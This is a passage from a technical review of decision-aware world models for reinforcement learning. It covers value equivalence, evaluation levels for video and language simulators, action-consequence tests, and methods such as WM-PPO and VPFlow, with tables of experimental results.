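Experiments suggest that a few goals are often enough to learn a fairly accurate model. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target, Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four target positions. They then fitted a model to the agents' action-values, without using any transitions from the environment. The action-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any training target, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed of rotation, even though none of the training goals had rewarded speed.

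This result on new rewards is more encouraging than MuZero's on Meta-World, but the two tests are hard to compare. Reacher is small, deterministic and fully observed, and the new policies could be trained from scratch in the extracted model, so an outdated policy prior could not limit them.

Letcher and colleagues trained one MountainCar agent on four goals about position and another on four goals about speed, then extracted a model from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Models from differently trained agents can therefore share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

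The theorems' error bounds also assume action-values that are nearly right for every state and action, so they may not apply to actions the agent has neglected. If the robot has never taken the ramp, its action-value for the ramp may be wrong under every goal, and solving the equations turns those errors into wrong dynamics. Training on several goals can still help indirectly, by sending the agent to more places. The results do not cover partly observed environments, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

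Vakalis found something similar about what a trained latent state contains. When Vakalis trained with one to four independent value targets, the latent state held the same number of the four half-hidden quantities, on average over three runs. In a separate control, giving a single target more weight did not add a second quantity. The targets were simple linear combinations, so the one-for-one count may not hold for more complicated rewards.

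### The trade-off with capacity

Value equivalence was attractive because it lets a small model ignore whatever doesn't affect decisions. Losses that match more values, latent states or pixels take away some of that freedom. A loss that made the model reproduce every pixel, or serve as many independent goals as there are states, would remove nearly all of it. A model too small to do this has to make errors somewhere, so the designer again faces the problem of where those errors fall.

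Self-consistency is different because it imposes no new facts about the environment. It is cheap for the same reason that it can entrench mistakes.

How much to add to the training depends on what the designer knows about later tasks. If the delivery robot will only serve three known customers, training on each customer's reward function can prepare its model for all three. The model can then also handle any weighted mixture of their rewards under a policy it already evaluates correctly. It can still leave out the warehouse lighting. If the later tasks are unknown, one of them may depend on the lighting, and the model then needs enough capacity to represent it.

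## Decision-aware training and testing of video and language world models

Large generative simulators learn to predict video frames or text, and engineers then use them to train or test agents. Their developers seldom know what the later tasks will be. The usual loss measures only prediction, so objective mismatch can arise here too. To address it, developers can test a simulator on the decisions it has to support, or change what it learns.

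### What papers on simulators measure

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a survey from June 2026, argues that the evidence for a model should match its claimed use, and sorts that evidence into eight levels:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look real? | Realism scores, human preference |
| 1 | Does it match a recorded future? | Pixel or latent error |
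| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| 3 | Does it obey physics? | Tests of contact, depth and object permanence |
| 4 | Does a different action change the outcome correctly? | Several actions tried from the same state |
| 5 | Are predicted rewards and successes right? | Calibration, value error |
| 6 | Does the model rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
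| 7 | Does using the model improve decisions? | Gain in real performance |

The order is only a rough guide, because a latent model without a decoder can fail at level 0 and still plan well.

The survey covers roughly forty papers that use world models to train policies, evaluate them or supply them with data. Levels 1 and 7 are the most common, and many papers report nothing else about the model. WoVR, for example, reports image quality and the robot's final success rate. A high success rate may be due to the simulator, the reward model, the learning algorithm or the choice of data. Only about a dozen papers check whether the simulator ranks fixed policies correctly. These counts come from the survey's tables, not from a full audit of every paper.

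Two benchmarks that measured both picture quality and usefulness found that models with better picture quality are not always more useful. WorldArena scores models on 16 video measures and also tests them as data sources, policy evaluators and planners, and the models rank differently on the two sets of tests. RoboWM-Bench converts generated videos into robot actions and finds that video quality does not reliably predict whether the actions work. The survey accepts that picture quality may be a good proxy for usefulness in some domains, provided someone has tested this.

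### What usually follows and what an action causes

Level 4 is the first that requires the model to answer a question about a chosen action. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, $o$ the observations and $a$ the actions. A video predictor can learn the first of these distributions without learning the second:

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H}\mid h_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(o_{t+1:t+H}\mid h_t,\,do(a_{t:t+H-1})\big)$$

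Predicting what usually follows under the behaviour policy is different from predicting what follows when someone sets the actions from outside, which is written with $do$. The survey gives a hypothetical example of a video model that shows the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives. Its videos could look excellent, but a planner could not use them to choose a grip.

Including the recorded actions as an input does not always solve this. Suppose a human operator drives the delivery robot and can see whether the aisle is blocked, but the robot's camera does not show it. The operator enters only when the aisle is clear, so every recorded trip into it succeeds, and the model assigns the aisle route a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A robot that enters without this information gets through 80% of the time, for an average return of 6.2, so it should have taken the ramp, which has a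 value of 7.

Researchers can identify the effects of actions from recordings if the recordings include whatever influenced the operator's choices and cover the alternative actions. This is harder with human video, because another model usually has to infer the actions. In that case, even resetting the scene does not isolate the simulator's error, since the inferred actions may be wrong.

The survey also defines an exploitability gap. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that an optimiser finds by using the model:

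$$\text{XGap}=J_{\tilde M}(\hat\pi)-J_M(\hat\pi)$$

This gap is the return that the model predicts for the policy minus the return that the policy actually earns. In the example with the human operator, it is 8 − 6.2 = 1.8. Essentially none of the forty papers surveyed reports this gap, although optimisation is known to favour policies whose returns the model overestimates.

The gap misses errors in the other direction. If the model is right about the aisle but undervalues the ramp, the gap is zero even though the robot loses 0.8 per trip. A second proposed measure, the shortfall against a strong reference policy, would reveal this loss, but only if someone has already found a better policy.

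### A test of action consequences

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, ran a level-4 test on TD-MPC2, the latent planner described earlier, rather than on a video generator. The test used two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. They retrained only the dynamics network of each released agent, using 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: expert demonstrations, the same kind of demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, or an even sweep of the workspace.

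For each test, they ran a sequence of actions, reset the simulator to the same state, and repeated the sequence with a small change to the first action. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the two resulting states and $\hat\Delta$ the difference that the model predicts. The score is

$$\text{AP}=\frac{\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

averaged over 34,400 changes, with more weight on changes that have larger effects. A perfect prediction scores 0. A model that ignores the change scores 1, and a higher score means that its predicted effect is worse than predicting no effect at all. The table gives the results after five steps.

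| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even sweep | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

Part of the error comes from the linear readout that converts latent states into positions. Even with perfect latent predictions, the scores would be 0.37 on Push and 0.19 on Peg.

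On Peg, the model trained on plain demonstrations scored above 1, so its predicted effects were worse than no prediction. Adding noise to the demonstrations nearly halved the score. The model trained on the even sweep did worst, probably because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover the whole workspace. Wide coverage is therefore not enough if there is little data where the agent works.

At five steps, the three models rank in the same order by ordinary state error as by AP. The clearest evidence that AP adds information comes from Peg after one step, where the two models trained on demonstrations, one without noise and one with it, had the same state error (0.025) but AP scores of 0.89 and 0.65. On Push after one step, however, noise made the score worse, raising it from 0.76 to 1.31. Gaggar and colleagues did not test whether a better score leads to better plans, and their method needs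 exact resets, so for now it works only in simulation.

### Letting a language agent choose its targets

Agents built on language models often learn about an environment by predicting the text it returns after each action. That text may leave out what the agent needs for its next decision. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, instead build the training targets from what the agent says it needs to know:

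1. **Ask the agent.** At each recorded state, the language model lists three things it believes about the environment and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
2. **Find evidence.** For each belief and question, a search retrieves relevant transitions from other episodes. The collection includes the recorded action at each state and three alternatives tried from the same state.
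3. **Write a target.** A larger language model uses this evidence to correct mistaken beliefs, answer questions where possible and describe the dynamics that matter for the decision.
4. **Train the agent.** The original model learns to produce this text from the current situation. It then learns from 32 demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning.

They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates for agents with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

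| World-model training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.6% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Next observation | 76.8% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| Agent's questions | 83.1% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the differences were larger in relative terms. The smaller agent solved 12.0% of ALFWorld tasks without world-model training, 3.1% after next-observation training and 24.7% with the new targets. The last figure fell to 18.0% when the agent's beliefs and questions were removed, and to 19.3% when retrieval was removed. The advantage remained when the 7B agent wrote its own targets, so it did not depend on help from a larger model.

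The targets are not always right. Three language models checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged 80% of the targets to be supported by the evidence. Human reviewers judged 70% to be supported in a smaller sample. The agent also stated its beliefs and questions only once, before training, so the targets could not reflect its later needs.

The loss is ordinary likelihood on text, so neither the model nor its use is trained on value. Decisions affect training only through the choice of text. The trained network receives no candidate action when it produces this text, so the method teaches an agent about its environment but does not build a simulator that a planner could query.

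### Valuing predicted observations

Another approach keeps next-observation prediction and judges the predictions by their value. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, add a world model to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the task, so the critic estimates its chance of success. Their method, WM-PPO, works as follows:

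1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation.
4. Training makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the other proposed actions less likely. The average of the four estimates becomes an extra target for the critic.
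5. The agent also replays parts of its episodes, tries a different action at a random step and continues to the end. These outcomes show how often the critic's preferences were right, and unreliable comparisons get less weight.
6. The world model trains on the new real transitions.

The critic matters because the amount of text that changes is a poor measure of progress. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may meet an essential condition but produce only one short sentence.

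The experiments used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a harder text environment with elementary science tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three runs with similar numbers of real steps.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with replayed branches | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Branches, with actions valued directly | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Branches, with predicted observations valued | 88.4% | 47.2% |
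| Full WM-PPO, with the extra critic target | 87.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, more than half of the gain over PPO came from the branches alone. Comparing the third and fourth rows shows the benefit of predicting observations, since the third method uses a network that values each action directly, without a world model. The differences of 4.0 and 1.1 points are small compared with the variation between runs. The world model did improve the comparisons between actions. In ScienceWorld, when the critic's preference was strongest and the two outcomes differed, the preferred action succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 76% for direct valuation.

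WM-PPO trains its world model by likelihood, and values affect only how the model is used. This lets the model learn from every observed transition, including those in failed episodes, while the critic adapts to the current policy. However, the model still needs new data as the policy changes. In a single run per environment, freezing the model after its initial training reduced success from 88.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld and from 47.2% to 38.7% on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, although the finished agent acts without the world model.

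### Training the model on distances to goals

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, train the model itself on values. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset without rewards and then has to reach whatever goal the user specifies. This setting gives value targets without a separate value estimate. If the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and the recording reaches the goal $d$ steps later, the return is

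$$R(d)=-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, a goal two steps away gives −1.9 and one ten steps away gives about −6.5.

1. **Choose a goal.** Training picks a recorded state and treats a later state from the same recording as the goal.
2. **Predict.** An encoder turns both into latent states, and the model predicts the next $H$ latent states from the recorded actions.
3. **Compare values.** A value network estimates the return from each predicted latent state to the goal. Leaving out steps after the goal, the loss is

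$$\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\big(\hat v(\hat z_{t+h},z_g)-R(d-h)\big)^2$$

where $z_g$ is the encoded goal. The loss trains the encoder, the dynamics and the value network together. It never compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the real one.

4. **Learn a policy.** A policy network turns random noise into short action sequences. It learns to choose sequences with high predicted values while staying close to those in the data.
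5. **Plan.** At test time, a search varies the noise instead of the actions, so the candidates stay close to recorded behaviour. It keeps those with the most predicted progress towards the goal.

On 17 datasets where the agent observes the state directly, VPFlow succeeded 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free baseline. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. VPFlow trailed one baseline on the image-based maze tasks, with a success rate of 61.0% compared with 68.2%.

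Much of this success depends on the search. Across all 30 datasets, the average was 28.0% without search, 10.0% with a search over raw actions and 52.1% with VPFlow's search over noise. Comparisons with other latent planners, which search over raw actions, therefore do not isolate the effect of value training.

A more direct test replaced the value loss with one that matches predicted latent states to real ones. This cut prediction error by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets but did not improve success on any of them. As with the JEPA planners, lower prediction error did not lead to better plans. On one image dataset, success fell from 79.2% to zero because the encoder collapsed to a latent state that was trivial to predict. This comparison was unfair to state prediction because the control had no safeguard against collapse. A drop from 78.4% to 28.0% on another dataset is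 better evidence for value training, because the agent observed the state directly and the encoder passed it on unchanged, so it could not collapse.

The formula for the return can overestimate value when outcomes involve chance. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is the shelf. Trips that reach it supply a target, but trips that end at a blocked aisle do not, because the shelf never appears later in those recordings. The model would then value the aisle as if it were always clear.

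### The case for general prediction

VPFlow trains on many goals at once, but each goal is to reach a given state as quickly as possible. A simulator shared by many agents may have to work for a robot that must not spill its load, another that must save battery and a third whose task nobody has yet specified. No single value function covers all these tasks, and a model that was value equivalent for every such agent might have to describe nearly the whole environment.

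The users of a shared simulator also can't tell its developers which details a future policy will need, and MuZero's weak transfer to new rewards suggests that this matters in practice. A model trained for general prediction keeps some details before anyone knows their use. It can also learn from large video collections that have no rewards. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* gives this as one reason video models have spread.

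Gao and colleagues also point out that the value of an outcome changes as the policy improves. A clean plate is worth little to an agent that cannot find the cabinet and much more to one that can. Washing the plate has the same effect for both agents, so they could share a model of that effect and use different critics.

These arguments support broad training, but they do not show that predicting everything equally well is the best use of limited capacity. Hours of video may also contain few examples of the action a future robot needs. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, agents trained to predict the next observation sometimes performed worse than agents with no world-model training.

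Developers can train a simulator broadly and still test it for each use. The June 2026 survey recommends that they state the tasks, policies, kinds of action and time horizon for which they claim the simulator works. The tests should include policies optimised inside the simulator as well as those that collected the data. For real robots, where exact resets and repeated trials are expensive, the survey suggests a smaller set of tests: trying alternative actions from a few matched starting positions, checking the ranking of three to five policies, and carrying out the plans that score highest in the simulator. These tests cover only a few policies, so a user whose policy behaves differently would have to repeat them.
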